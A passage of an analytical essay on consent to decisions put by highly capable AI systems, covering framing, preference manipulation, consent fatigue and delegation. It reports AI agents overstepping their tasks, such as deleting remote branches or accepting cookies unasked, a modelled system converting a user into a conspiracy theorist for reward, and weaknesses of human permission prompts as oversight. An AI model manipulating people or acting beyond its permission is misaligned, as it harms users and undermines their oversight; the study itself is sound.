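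This reply answers the charge of demotion, but a rule that binds only one party can still disadvantage the other. The day after officers discovered Walton with Nehls, officials moved him to another prison. A prisoner who wants to join a forbidden drug trial loses the opportunity even though the rule restricts only the researchers. Her exclusion is less insulting because the regulations are based on the constraints of prison, not on any defect in prisoners.

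How much the lost opportunity matters depends on what was lost. Taylor has no right to an affair with Gregory, so she has little ground for complaint if his employer forbids it. A patient would have a much stronger complaint if a rule barred her from accepting a life-saving operation that only a very capable AI system could perform. For such proposals, the prisoner-research rules are a better model than the custody rule, because they permit studies that are likely to benefit the participant.

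If a system becomes more capable than everyone, lawmakers could likewise restrict what it may ask people for and still treat them as competent adults.

### What could trigger a rule for AI

The custody rule works well partly because detention and authority are easy to verify. A similar rule for AI would need a fact that is equally easy to verify, and a capability score is the obvious candidate. Lawmakers could void agreements obtained by any system that scores above a certain level on tests of persuasion or prediction.

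When Seventh Circuit judges considered a presumption of nonconsent, they asked whether it should cover all prison officials or only those who can affect a prisoner's conditions. A job title is easy to check but may include people with little power, while assessing an official's actual influence requires the kind of inquiry that a bright-line rule should avoid. A capability score is meant to measure influence directly, but persuasion results vary between subjects and countries, and an update can change a system's abilities overnight. Developers already use manipulation thresholds to decide which models need safeguards. If a high score also voided customers' agreements, developers would have a strong reason to keep scores down. A score seems more useful for deciding which systems to examine than for deciding whose consent counts.

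Lawmakers could instead list kinds of decision, such as irreversible surgery, the sale of a home and participation in risky experiments, as the prisoner-research regulations list kinds of study. Nobody would then have to measure the system or the person. The rule would also cover fairly weak systems, but that may be acceptable if it avoids disputes about how strong each one is. Drawing the boundaries is the harder problem. The Seventh Circuit judges wondered whether a kiss, a touch on the thigh or verbal harassment should trigger their presumption, and lawmakers would face similar questions about a series of small loans that together equal a mortgage. They could resolve some of these questions by counting the total over a year.

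A rule could also depend on whether the system has a stake in the answer. The parole provision in the prisoner-research rules removes a benefit that might induce the prisoner to say yes, whereas a stake rule would remove the asker's benefit or forbid an asker who has one from seeking consent. Contracts show whether a company earns a commission on each agreement, and training records may show whether developers rewarded a model for getting people to agree. The definition of a stake would have to be narrow, because almost any system that pursues a goal has some interest in people's cooperation. The rule would still miss a system that has nothing to gain but is wrong about what is good for people.

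A rule can combine two of these facts, as section 2243(b) does by requiring both detention and authority. Lawmakers could prohibit a system from seeking consent to any decision on the list if its operator would profit from the person's agreement. A patient could still have the operation, but someone with nothing to gain would have to explain it and ask for her consent. That person would also need information about the operation from a source other than the system.

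## When a consent requirement blocks every action

Participants in the online discussion of superintelligence worried that a system built to seek consent would get it too easily. Designers who share that worry might require the system to treat any agreement it has influenced as void. But then the system could never get permission for anything, because it can't ask a question without influencing the answer.

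### From the choice of words to paralysis

Yusuf needs a new heart valve, and a far more capable system could fit one. The system predicts that he will agree if it tells him that 90 of every 100 patients survive the operation, and refuse if it tells him that 10 die. It could give him both figures, but he may give more weight to whichever he hears first. It could show him a pie chart, but Chwang points out in *Consent’s Been Framed* that even the colours may matter, since a patient might pay more attention to whatever is in red.

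The medium of a request can also affect how much pressure people feel to consent. In an experiment described in *Forms of Commitment*, researchers asked participants to allow an unrestricted search of their smartphones. Those asked in writing felt more pressure than those asked aloud.

A person's answer can also depend on when the system asks. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal change how people judge risks. People who plan to wait for a larger reward also often switch to a smaller, immediate one as the choice gets closer. Yusuf might accept the operation after a bad night and refuse it after a good lunch. If the system knows this, then by choosing when to ask, it also chooses his answer, and it can't avoid doing so by postponing the question.

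The argument for paralysis runs as follows:

1. The system may operate only with Yusuf's valid consent.
2. To get his consent, it has to ask him, which means choosing words, a medium and a moment.
3. Those choices influence his answer.
4. Any influence from a far more persuasive party voids consent.
5. So the system can never get Yusuf's valid consent, and may never operate.

The claim that *any* influence voids consent is the doubtful step. A human surgeon also chooses her words, medium and timing, though she seldom knows which of these would change a particular patient's mind. Perhaps it is using that knowledge to get a yes that voids consent. A system that chose its words for another reason, such as clarity, could then still obtain valid consent, although it would be hard to confirm that this was the real reason.

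Designers could instead make the system choose at random between equivalent wordings. Yusuf's answer might then depend partly on chance, which falls short of full self-government, but nobody would have steered him. If even a random choice of wording voids his consent, it is hard to explain why a surgeon's unplanned choice of words doesn't.

### Asking how to ask

If the system needs Yusuf's consent to how it asks him something before it asks, it can never ask him anything. Letting him decide how he wants to be asked doesn't help, because the system has to choose the wording and timing of that question too, which would also require his consent, and so on. Similarly, a pupil who had to ask aloud for permission before saying anything could never speak.

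Between people, this regress does little harm because the influence usually fades. A nurse's tone when she offers a morning or afternoon appointment has little effect on whether the patient has the operation. But the influence of a system that predicts well doesn't have to fade. If it can predict that Yusuf will refuse things in the afternoon, it can determine his answer about the valve by how it asks about the appointment.

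The law stops the regress by letting people approach others in some ways without first getting consent. In *When Exceptions are the Norm*, Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019) use tort law, which covers wrongs such as unwanted touching, to work out how robots should treat people. The law presumes a woman's consent when a stranger taps her on the shoulder to ask for directions, because he reasonably believes she would agree if asked and the contact is minor and customary. Presumed consent also protects someone who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of the way of traffic.

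This solution works less well across a wide capability gap. People have not yet developed customs about which approaches are acceptable from a system that can foresee the effect of each word. And having to believe that someone would agree if asked restrains a stranger, but it wouldn't restrain a system that could get people to agree to almost anything.

Better prediction can also make fewer actions permissible. Sarathy and colleagues describe a man who shakes a woman's hand after a business meeting, unaware that she objects to being touched. He can say in his defense that he reasonably believed she was willing, but not if he knew she objected. A system that predicts people well would often know about such objections, so it could use this defense less often.

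Designers can still end the regress by exempting requests from the consent constraint. They would then need some other limit on requests, such as a wording and time set in advance.

### What framing effects imply for ordinary consent

Philosophers have had much the same argument about framing effects in medicine, such as the effect of the two survival figures on Yusuf. These effects are common, so if they void consent, much ordinary consent is void. If they don't, consent can be valid despite some influence that has nothing to do with reasons.

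The philosopher Jason Hanna accepted the more drastic conclusion in 2011. As Chwang reports the argument, consent is invalid when the person giving it is vulnerable to framing, and since nobody seems able to solve this problem, consent may have no independent moral force. If Hanna is right, the paralysis argument isn't specific to AI, because Yusuf's human surgeon is in the same position as the system. But *Flawed Consent* requires any account of flawed consent to leave enough room for consent to make a moral difference, and Hanna's view doesn't.

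Chwang answers by treating framing like ignorance. A customer can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists are badly hurt. He can also validly buy it because the seller said that 90% of riders are satisfied, even if he would not have bought it if told that 10% are dissatisfied. Surgery is different because more is at stake and because patients can't easily find out what doctors know. Chwang argues that if ignorance can void consent to surgery for these reasons, framing can too.

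Chwang thinks doctors should remove framing effects, just as they remove ignorance by informing patients. Psychologists call this debiasing. A patient is free of the effect when she would still consent if her doctor had described the options in any other equivalent way. Doctors could explain framing to patients, or ask them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option. Chwang cites a study in which a questionnaire that asked for such a list eliminated framing effects in medical decisions.

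Debiasing might produce a regress of its own. A patient might accept an operation however it is described when told to think like a scientist, but always refuse it when told to think like an insurance agent. Chwang replies that there is no evidence yet that this happens, and that doctors could debias patients a second time if it did. They wouldn't have to continue forever, because debiased consent requires them to deal only with the most important effects, just as informed consent doesn't require patients to know everything about an operation.

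That is sensible advice for doctors, but it doesn't settle which effects count when the asker can invent descriptions that no doctor would think of. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Yusuf would stick to his yes under any one new description, independently of the others. The chance that he would stick to it under all of 100 such descriptions is 0.6%. If valid consent had to hold under every possible description, hardly anyone could give it.

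Those descriptions exist whether or not anybody thinks of them. A test that counted them all would also void Yusuf's consent to a human surgeon, merely because a cleverer speaker could have talked him out of it, which seems absurd. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, a reply to Hanna, denies that a tendency to change one's choice between equivalent descriptions invalidates consent by itself. A better test would depend on which descriptions the asker considered and why it picked the one it used.

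*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* rejects both Hanna's conclusion and Chwang's remedy. It expresses strong doubt that debiasing works, partly because so many small features of a choice can bias people. It then argues that even if framing is a kind of manipulation, a doctor can't avoid it. Every description would be equally wrong in this respect, so the wrong gives her no reason to prefer one to another. She should choose the description that steers the patient towards his own good, meaning the treatment that best achieves what he wants.

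The philosopher Robert Noggle describes a case that seems to be a counterexample to this. Jones is on a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and he takes the chance to knock a rival for a job out of the door. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that Jones should have bumped people harmlessly or helpfully, so the case counts only against nudging people into harm.

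This would let the system act, but it could also leave people less room to decide for themselves. A doctor choosing between two descriptions leaves most patients that room, but a system that searches thousands of descriptions for one that produces the answer it thinks best for Yusuf has more or less made the decision for him. The argument from unavoidability doesn't justify that search, because the system has to use some wording but doesn't have to look for the most effective one.

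### A strict definition used as a constraint

Designers who want to program a consent constraint need a definition of valid consent. Singh's *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) offers a starting point. In its main example, before an app posts a picture of Alice with her friends, it should make sure that the friends agree. More generally, anyone an action might harm should ideally consent to it.

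Most of Singh's nine criteria resemble the five usual conditions for valid consent, but some demand more. For example, the person must have true and complete beliefs about the matter and give it their full attention. Singh presents the criteria as a basis for research, not as a finished rule, but this section considers what would happen if a system had to satisfy all of them before acting.

If a person meets each of the nine criteria 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, all nine hold only 63% of the time. If Alice is in the picture with ten friends, the chance that all ten give valid consent is about 1%. A friend who is distracted is also more likely to misunderstand, so failures would cluster and the true figures would be higher. Even so, a new train timetable that slightly inconveniences a million people would have almost no chance of getting valid consent from all of them.

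Two of the criteria also conflict more as the asker becomes more capable. A surgeon can tell Yusuf most of what she knows about how a valve will affect him. A system that foresaw thousands of effects on his life would have more to tell him than he could take in with his full attention. Requiring only the relevant facts helps, but someone has to decide which ones are relevant. Singh recognises part of the difficulty and asks for ways of obtaining consent that are "explicit yet not tedious".

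A constraint of this kind also forbids the system from acting when consent is in doubt. If it can't tell whether Yusuf was paying attention, it must leave his heart alone, and the definition gives no weight to what then happens to him.

### When the system can change what people want

So far, Yusuf's preferences have stayed fixed while his answers varied. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the harder case in which a system changes the preferences themselves. Their model contains states of the world (*s*), actions (*a*), and the person's cognitive state (*θ*), which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. A transition function gives the probability that an action will lead to each new *s* and *θ*. Each *θ* has a reward function, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>, which scores actions as a person in that state would. The same person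 can therefore score an action differently before and after the system influences him.

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. With that outlook, he scores being shown the theories −100 and doing nothing 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores being shown them 100 and doing nothing −100. The table gives the total scores over three steps, starting from Bob's original outlook.

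| What the system does | Total by original Bob's scores | Total by converted Bob's scores | Total by Bob's scores at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows him conspiracy theories every time | −300 | 300 | 100 |

A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction at each step will convert him, because it loses 100 once and gains 100 every time after that. Once converted, he would happily consent to more.

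Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences the system should serve.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Allows any influence that the person comes to approve of |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences that people might have outgrown |
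| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on improving them, and can still reward bad influence |
| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Makes the system less useful, and can still reward influence such as clickbait |
| One set that designers consider correct | Requires designers to make that choice, and can still reward influence away from it |
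| Every set the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" concludes that every rule it examines either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious. Its most careful proposal, ParetoUD, lets the system act only if the person would judge the result at least as good as inaction in every cognitive state they could reach. In Bob's case, only inaction meets this condition, because his original self would rate each conspiracy theory 110 points lower than doing nothing. ParetoUD in effect extends ordinary consent from the person's present self to every self they could become.

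Carroll and colleagues then tell a different story with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it does, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, even the ones she gets when she is tired. Many people would think the trainer did well and the system that converted Bob did badly. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the scores can get both right, so designers also have to judge which influence is legitimate.

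These tiny examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of changing preferences. They study what a system should aim at rather than when it has permission to act, but permission raises the same problem when the system can choose whether to ask Bob before or after it converts him.

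Kanwal and Tran instead regard influence on preferences as inevitable and want designers to govern how preferences develop. For example, they want people's preferences to remain coherent, and they want people to endorse them on reflection, base them on good evidence and be safe from manipulation. Requiring good evidence would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, but requiring endorsement might not, because Bob may sincerely endorse his new outlook after his conversion. Designers would also still have to decide which influence counts as manipulation, so this is more an agenda for solving the problem than a solution.

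### Inaction and manufactured refusals

Patients can die because a system does nothing, even though inaction may look safe. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients like Yusuf die within a year without a new valve, compared with 10 of every 100 who have the operation. If a rule voids the consent of 1,000 patients who would have accepted, and no one else can operate, 200 more of them die within the year. The system hasn't wronged them by touching them without permission, but the people who wrote the rule are partly responsible for those deaths.

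It can also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against a policy of inaction, but acknowledge that such a policy is hard to define in practice. If a system already schedules a hospital's surgeries, inaction could mean repeating last week's schedule, cancelling every surgery or handing the work back to the staff, and each of these would help some patients and harm others.

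A persuader can induce refusal as well as acceptance. An insurer that saves money whenever a patient declines surgery could have its system tell Yusuf that 10 in 100 patients die. In the earlier model of Grace's investments, an adviser who wants her to refuse, and can choose between just two presentations, gets her to refuse 96% of the good ones and 99.75% of the bad ones. An investment she refuses has a 49% chance of being good, so the bank learns almost nothing from her refusal. The adviser who wanted her to accept needed about 50 presentations to make her acceptance nearly as uninformative. Refusal is easier to induce here because Grace was already inclined to refuse.

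Yusuf's refusal still binds the surgeon, as other mistaken refusals do, even if the insurer's system caused it. A constraint that checks only acceptances for undue influence would therefore not stop the insurer.

### Loosening the requirement

Designers could tolerate influence below a set level, for example by letting the system's wording change the chance of agreement by at most 5 percentage points. If there is no neutral wording to measure from, they could test several standard wordings and limit the difference in agreement rates between them. The system could then still act, but a limit that looks small for one patient can be large for a population. If a system puts a proposal to a million people and always picks the most favourable wording, 5 points could mean 50,000 extra agreements, possibly all from people whose answer depended entirely on the wording. The limit works better if the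 system also doesn't choose which wording each person hears.

Another option is to require consent only for grave or irreversible acts. This ends the regress, because asking a question is usually neither, and it lets the new train timetable go ahead. It also fits Chwang's view that buying a bicycle demands less than agreeing to surgery. However, someone who is free to change her mind may no longer want to, since Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it. This option also doesn't help Yusuf, because designers would keep the requirement for acts like his operation.

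The system could instead compare its proposal with what would happen otherwise. Yusuf's operation passes this test because it cuts his risk of death from 30% to 10%. But if beating the default were enough, his refusal wouldn't matter, and the consent requirement would become a rule about welfare. It is safer to require his consent as well as the comparison. The system could then operate if independent doctors confirmed that surgery was better for him than waiting, and if he agreed after someone other than the system had decided in advance how and when to ask him.

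Yusuf could then have his new valve without proving that nothing had influenced him. He would still have to think about the question, which he may not do if it is the system's fortieth that day.

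## When approval becomes a formality

Yusuf's heart operation might be the fortieth thing the system has asked him about that day. He said yes to the other 39 requests, which may have been harmless, such as moving an appointment or sending his address to a pharmacy. If he says yes to the operation out of habit, he gives hollow consent, even though the system never tried to persuade him. A very strict consent constraint would stop the system from ever acting, but a system that asks about everything can turn the constraint into a formality by causing consent fatigue, the decline in attention that sets in when people get too many requests for approval.

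### How harmless requests hide a harmful one

Suppose Yusuf has 20 minutes a day to review requests and needs two minutes to understand each one, so he can properly consider ten a day. Four requests a year would harm him, and he always refuses those if he considers them properly. When more than ten requests arrive in a day, he picks ten at random to consider and approves the rest unread.

| Requests per day | Time for each if he reads them all | Share he considers properly | Harmful requests he approves per year |
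|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 minutes | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 1 minute | 50% | 2 |
| 40 | 30 seconds | 25% | 3 |
| 200 | 6 seconds | 5% | 3.8 |

The requests beyond the first ten are harmless, but they make him less safe because they compete for his attention with the four that matter. His protection is complete up to ten requests a day and then declines gradually. Habit could make the decline steeper, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests may stop considering even ten a day.

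Yusuf could read faster. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people each approved or refused 18 actions by a simulated AI assistant, spending about eight seconds on each action. At that speed, Yusuf could answer 150 requests in 20 minutes. But the participants approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, such as reading private messages.

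Not reading requests can even be sensible. At ten requests a day, Yusuf spends about 30 hours reading for every harmful request he catches. At 40 a day, reading everything would take him about 122 hours for each harmful request he caught. That would be worthwhile to prevent a needless heart operation but not to save a wasted £20, and he can't tell which is at stake until he reads the request.

A wide capability gap adds to the problem even if the system has no special skill at persuasion or prediction. A system that does a week's work in an hour also produces a week's worth of decisions for a person to approve, and that person thinks no faster than before.

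### Consent dialogs, terms of service and cookies

People clicked through requests long before AI agents existed. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that showed the decision was voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more likely they were to accept. Böhme and Köpsell used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones. They suspect that licence agreements had trained people to accept anything that looked like one.

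Organisations that ask for consent may all draw on the same limited supply of people's attention. A hospital that sends one careful request a year may still get answers given without much thought, because other organisations have already got its patients into the habit of clicking "accept".

*The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) reports a study of whether people notice what they are accepting. Participants signed up for NameDrop, an invented social network. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, and 93% agreed to them. The terms said that NameDrop would share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would give up their first-born child as payment. Ninety-eight per cent of participants missed these clauses, so most of the 7% who declined the terms must have had some other reason.

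Cookie banners became common after the GDPR took effect in 2018. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports three field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website. Visitors were more likely to respond to a notice in the lower left part of the screen, although its position has nothing to do with whether they wanted to be tracked. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) describes an experiment with 150 university students in two countries. Students who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than the control group, were worse at recalling what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. They probably put little judgement into choices they couldn't recall.

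Some people may accept cookies because they don't mind them. In *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), participants installed a browser extension that randomly varied the design of cookie banners. They accepted all cookies more than half the time even without "dark patterns", designs that nudge people towards sharing data. That could reflect fatigue, indifference or a real preference. The most effective dark pattern hid some options behind one more click, which suggests that many people didn't care enough about their choice to make that click.

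These results are about people, so similar habits could affect how they answer an AI system. But a careless answer to a cookie banner seldom does much harm. A patient would probably read a request to consent to heart surgery more carefully, if she noticed that it was different from the others.

### How people answer AI agents

AI coding agents edit files and run shell commands on a programmer's computer, and many ask for permission as they go. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

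An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users aren't paying attention, because careful reviewers also approve almost everything when few commands are dangerous. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%.

People may also save their attention for the requests that need it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 20.6% said they approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so carelessness may be more common than these figures suggest.

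Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users read some of what they approve. The difference is weaker evidence that they ignore permission requests, because a plan contains more to disagree with, and a user may reject a good plan just to improve it.

A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

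The company used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Unless the dangerous prompt's position was random, those who reached 50 prompts may simply have been the people who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch dangerous commands three times as often and still miss most of them.

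If users approve 97% of ordinary commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, an approval has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, which falls to about 1.02 after 50 prompts. Grace's yes to an adviser with 50 presentations was about as uninformative, with a ratio of 1.08. The comparison is rough, because the 97% comes from real users and the 86.4% from testers, but it suggests that repetition can make a yes as uninformative as skilled persuasion does.

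Independent evidence from a related task is less clear. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

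Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers who find fewer faults would also approve more and comment less, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' code may have improved. The reviewers also approved far less than 97% of what they saw. People may stay more alert when judging finished work than when approving one command after another.

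Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows every instruction inside the file, which the user would have to open to check.

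### Whether a habitual yes is valid

Hollow consent isn't always invalid. Millum and Bromwich's minimal account requires a person to share the asker's understanding of what she is permitting, but not to think hard about it. Someone who lets the system move his dental appointment for the tenth time knows well enough what he is allowing. Participants in Demaree-Cotton and Sommers's experiments also tended to count a thoughtless yes as consent when the person could have thought about it.

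NameDrop's users didn't think they were giving up a child, even if the company supposedly understood the contract that way. A defender of the contract could argue that they knowingly accepted whatever the terms contained, but no honest company could believe that people who clicked "agree" meant to include their children. The argument is plausible for ordinary terms, such as those about advertising or lost passwords.

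The asker's conduct matters too. If a system sends Yusuf 200 requests a day and knows that he can consider only ten, it uses up the attention he needs to decide. On Dougherty's account of askers' duties, the system can't rely on an answer he was too tired to think about. Responsibility is harder to assign when 40 organisations send him five requests each, since none of them has asked too often. His consent to a serious request might still be invalid, since Dougherty allows that consent can fail without anyone being at fault.

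### Approving a goal but not the acts

People can avoid a stream of requests by approving a broad goal and letting an agent work out the details. The agent, or other agents it delegates to, may then do things that nobody approved. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) uses the term "consent chain degradation" to describe how consent becomes less specific, less valid and less suited to the situation as agents delegate to one another.

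In one example, a resident tells a household robot to keep the house tidy. The robot assigns the kitchen to a second robot and tells it to arrange for a third to dispose of expired items. Each robot interprets its instructions reasonably, but the resident never agreed to let them throw away her belongings.

Software agents have made similar mistakes. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a piece of code). The request stated a goal but left the agent to choose how to meet it. The agent set out to delete branches on a remote server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

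Information about what the person wanted can also get lost when one machine passes a task to another. Haklidir describes a patient who agrees to let a robot nurse help with her daily care. The robot nurse sends a request for a medicine to a pharmacy robot, which has a bedside robot give it to the patient. The bedside robot has no information about what the patient said about her preferences or how she felt when she agreed. Anthropic describes a software version of this problem. When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives it as a user message, so the task looks as if the user had authorised it.

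Haklidir proposes a score from 0 to 1 for deciding when a robot must ask for consent again. In the medicine example, how irreversible the act is has a weight of 0.4, while the time since the patient consented, the number of delegations and the vagueness of her original consent each have a weight of 0.2. Giving her a pill three hours after she consented scores 0.495, which is above the chosen limit of 0.45, so the robot must ask her again. Moving her pillow scores 0.215, so the robot may go ahead without asking.

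With these numbers, the score for the pill passes 0.45 after 72 minutes even if nothing else changes. Her original consent weakens gradually, but the robot's permission ends at that point. Haklidir chose the weights and the limit for illustration, and the paper has no data on how much consent real chains of agents lose.

The remedy brings back the original problem, because a cautious limit produces more requests. Haklidir acknowledges that people asked to renew their consent too often will start to approve without thinking, and that designers need experiments to find the right limit. The system would also ask before any irreversible act, whatever the score. This rule protects the resident's belongings, but a robot clearing out a cupboard could still ask her about each jar.

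People sometimes delegate consent to software. In *Invisible Consent*, Saito, Kataiwa and colleagues (2026) used mock websites with cookie banners to test AI agents that browse the web for their users. The agents tended to accept the cookies because that was the easiest way to continue. The website then records the user's consent, though the user may not know it was requested.

Even without a chain of agents, people can agree to more than they can foresee. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) discusses a voice actor who lets a company use recordings of his voice for audiobooks. The resulting model could make his voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Asking him to approve each new sentence would exhaust him, but a single broad permission would cover uses he never imagined.

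### Ways of asking less

The most direct remedy is to ask only about the acts that matter most. If a filter cut Yusuf's 40 daily requests to ten and still showed him every harmful one, he would have time to consider them all and would refuse all four harmful requests a year. If the filter missed 11% of the harmful ones, he would suffer about one harmful act every two years, still far fewer than three a year.

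The 11% comes from Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. The check may do worse in practice. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of those misses, the check detected the danger but, like the agent, wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

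A good filter would make Yusuf safer, but the 30 requests he no longer sees would go ahead without his specific permission, and somebody else would have decided they didn't matter. He might care a lot about who gets his address. He could regain some control by choosing the filter's rules himself and giving that one decision his full attention.

Yan tested standing permissions of this kind. Thirty-five people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or reading private information, before they supervised the simulated assistant. These settings cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the share of actions beyond the assistant's task that these people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action separately.

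Most of the participants with rules hadn't really decided anything in advance, since 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They approved 67% of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about, compared with 40% in the group without rules. The experiment doesn't show why, but they may have relaxed because they thought their rules already protected them. Yan also recruited some of them after the other participants, so the comparison isn't fully random.

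A firmer rule can work better. In this experiment, "never" would have blocked every unnecessary reading of private information without stopping anything the task required, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. This is understandable, because they didn't know what the assistant would ask for. Anyone who chooses "allow" or "never" can no longer judge later cases individually, even those they would have wanted to treat differently.

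An assistant could instead learn to answer for its user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes one that predicts whether a person would grant access to data. It was right 66.9% of the time without any of the person's past decisions, and adding one to four of them improved its accuracy by 10.8%. But a correct prediction isn't consent, as the case of the borrowed car shows. Past answers may also be misleading. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since an assistant that learned from a tired person's clicks would keep approving requests that person had stopped reading.

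In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's cookie rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with a single click, then wait six months after a refusal before asking again. Browsers would also be able to send people's choices to websites automatically. People would see fewer banners and could make one considered choice instead of hundreds of careless ones. However, that one choice would cover websites a person might have wanted to treat differently, and if most people never changed their browser's settings, whoever chose the defaults would in effect decide for them.

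In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, rather than user approval of each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users can switch back, and the company still advises them to review high-stakes changes themselves. The new default may well protect them better than prompts they don't read. But a company benefits when the agent it sells works without stopping to ask for approval. Customers who can't review every action can't easily check whether the company has set the default in their interest, so they may need an independent body to check for them.

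## Institutions that authorise in a person's place

An independent body that checks a company's default settings helps customers who can't check for themselves, but it doesn't decide for them. An unconscious patient needs someone to decide for her, because her doctors can't ask whether they may operate. Medicine and medical research have detailed rules for such cases. Some of these rules rely on institutional authorisation, which is permission given by a body such as a court, review board or legislature in place of the person affected.

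### Surrogate decisions

Suppose Rosa needs her appendix out but is delirious with fever. Her doctors must first establish that she can't make this decision and that it can't wait until she can. They then look for instructions she gave earlier, such as a written refusal of some treatment. If those don't settle the matter, they turn to a surrogate, who may be someone Rosa appointed, a relative next in line by law, or a court-appointed guardian. The doctors explain the operation to the surrogate as they would have explained it to Rosa.

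In American practice, the surrogate should generally choose as Rosa would have chosen, which lawyers call substituted judgement. If nobody knows what she would have wanted, the surrogate chooses what is best for her. In England and Wales, the decision-maker must instead act in her best interests from the start, taking her past and present wishes into account. Either way, Rosa decides for herself again once she recovers.

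Much of Rosa's authority survives, because someone considers this operation for her in particular, can refuse it, and is supposed to take her values seriously. But she loses the right to make her own mistakes. Her brother can't refuse surgery for a poor reason, as she could if she were well, and a court can overrule him if he tries.

A surrogate may be unsure which of a person's values to follow. Den Hartogh notes that writers disagree about whether to judge a decision by a person's present priorities or by more permanent values that have guided her life. For example, a lifelong vegetarian with dementia may ask for a ham sandwich every day. If her surrogate refuses out of loyalty to her earlier values, he overrules her present wishes.

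### Emergency research without consent

Some decisions come too fast for a surrogate. If a man's heart stops in the street, paramedics have minutes to treat him, and researchers who want to test a new drug for cardiac arrest may find nobody to ask. In 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made what the FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996) calls a "narrow exception" for such trials. The procedure is set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*:

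1. The company or other sponsor behind the trial files a separate application with the FDA, which must state clearly that the trial may include people unable to consent.
2. Researchers or the review board consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. Before the trial starts, those communities must also receive its plans, risks and expected benefits.
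3. An institutional review board, a committee that reviews research on people, decides whether to approve the trial. It must find that patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, consent isn't feasible, and the trial could benefit the participants themselves. A licensed physician who has no other part in the trial must agree.
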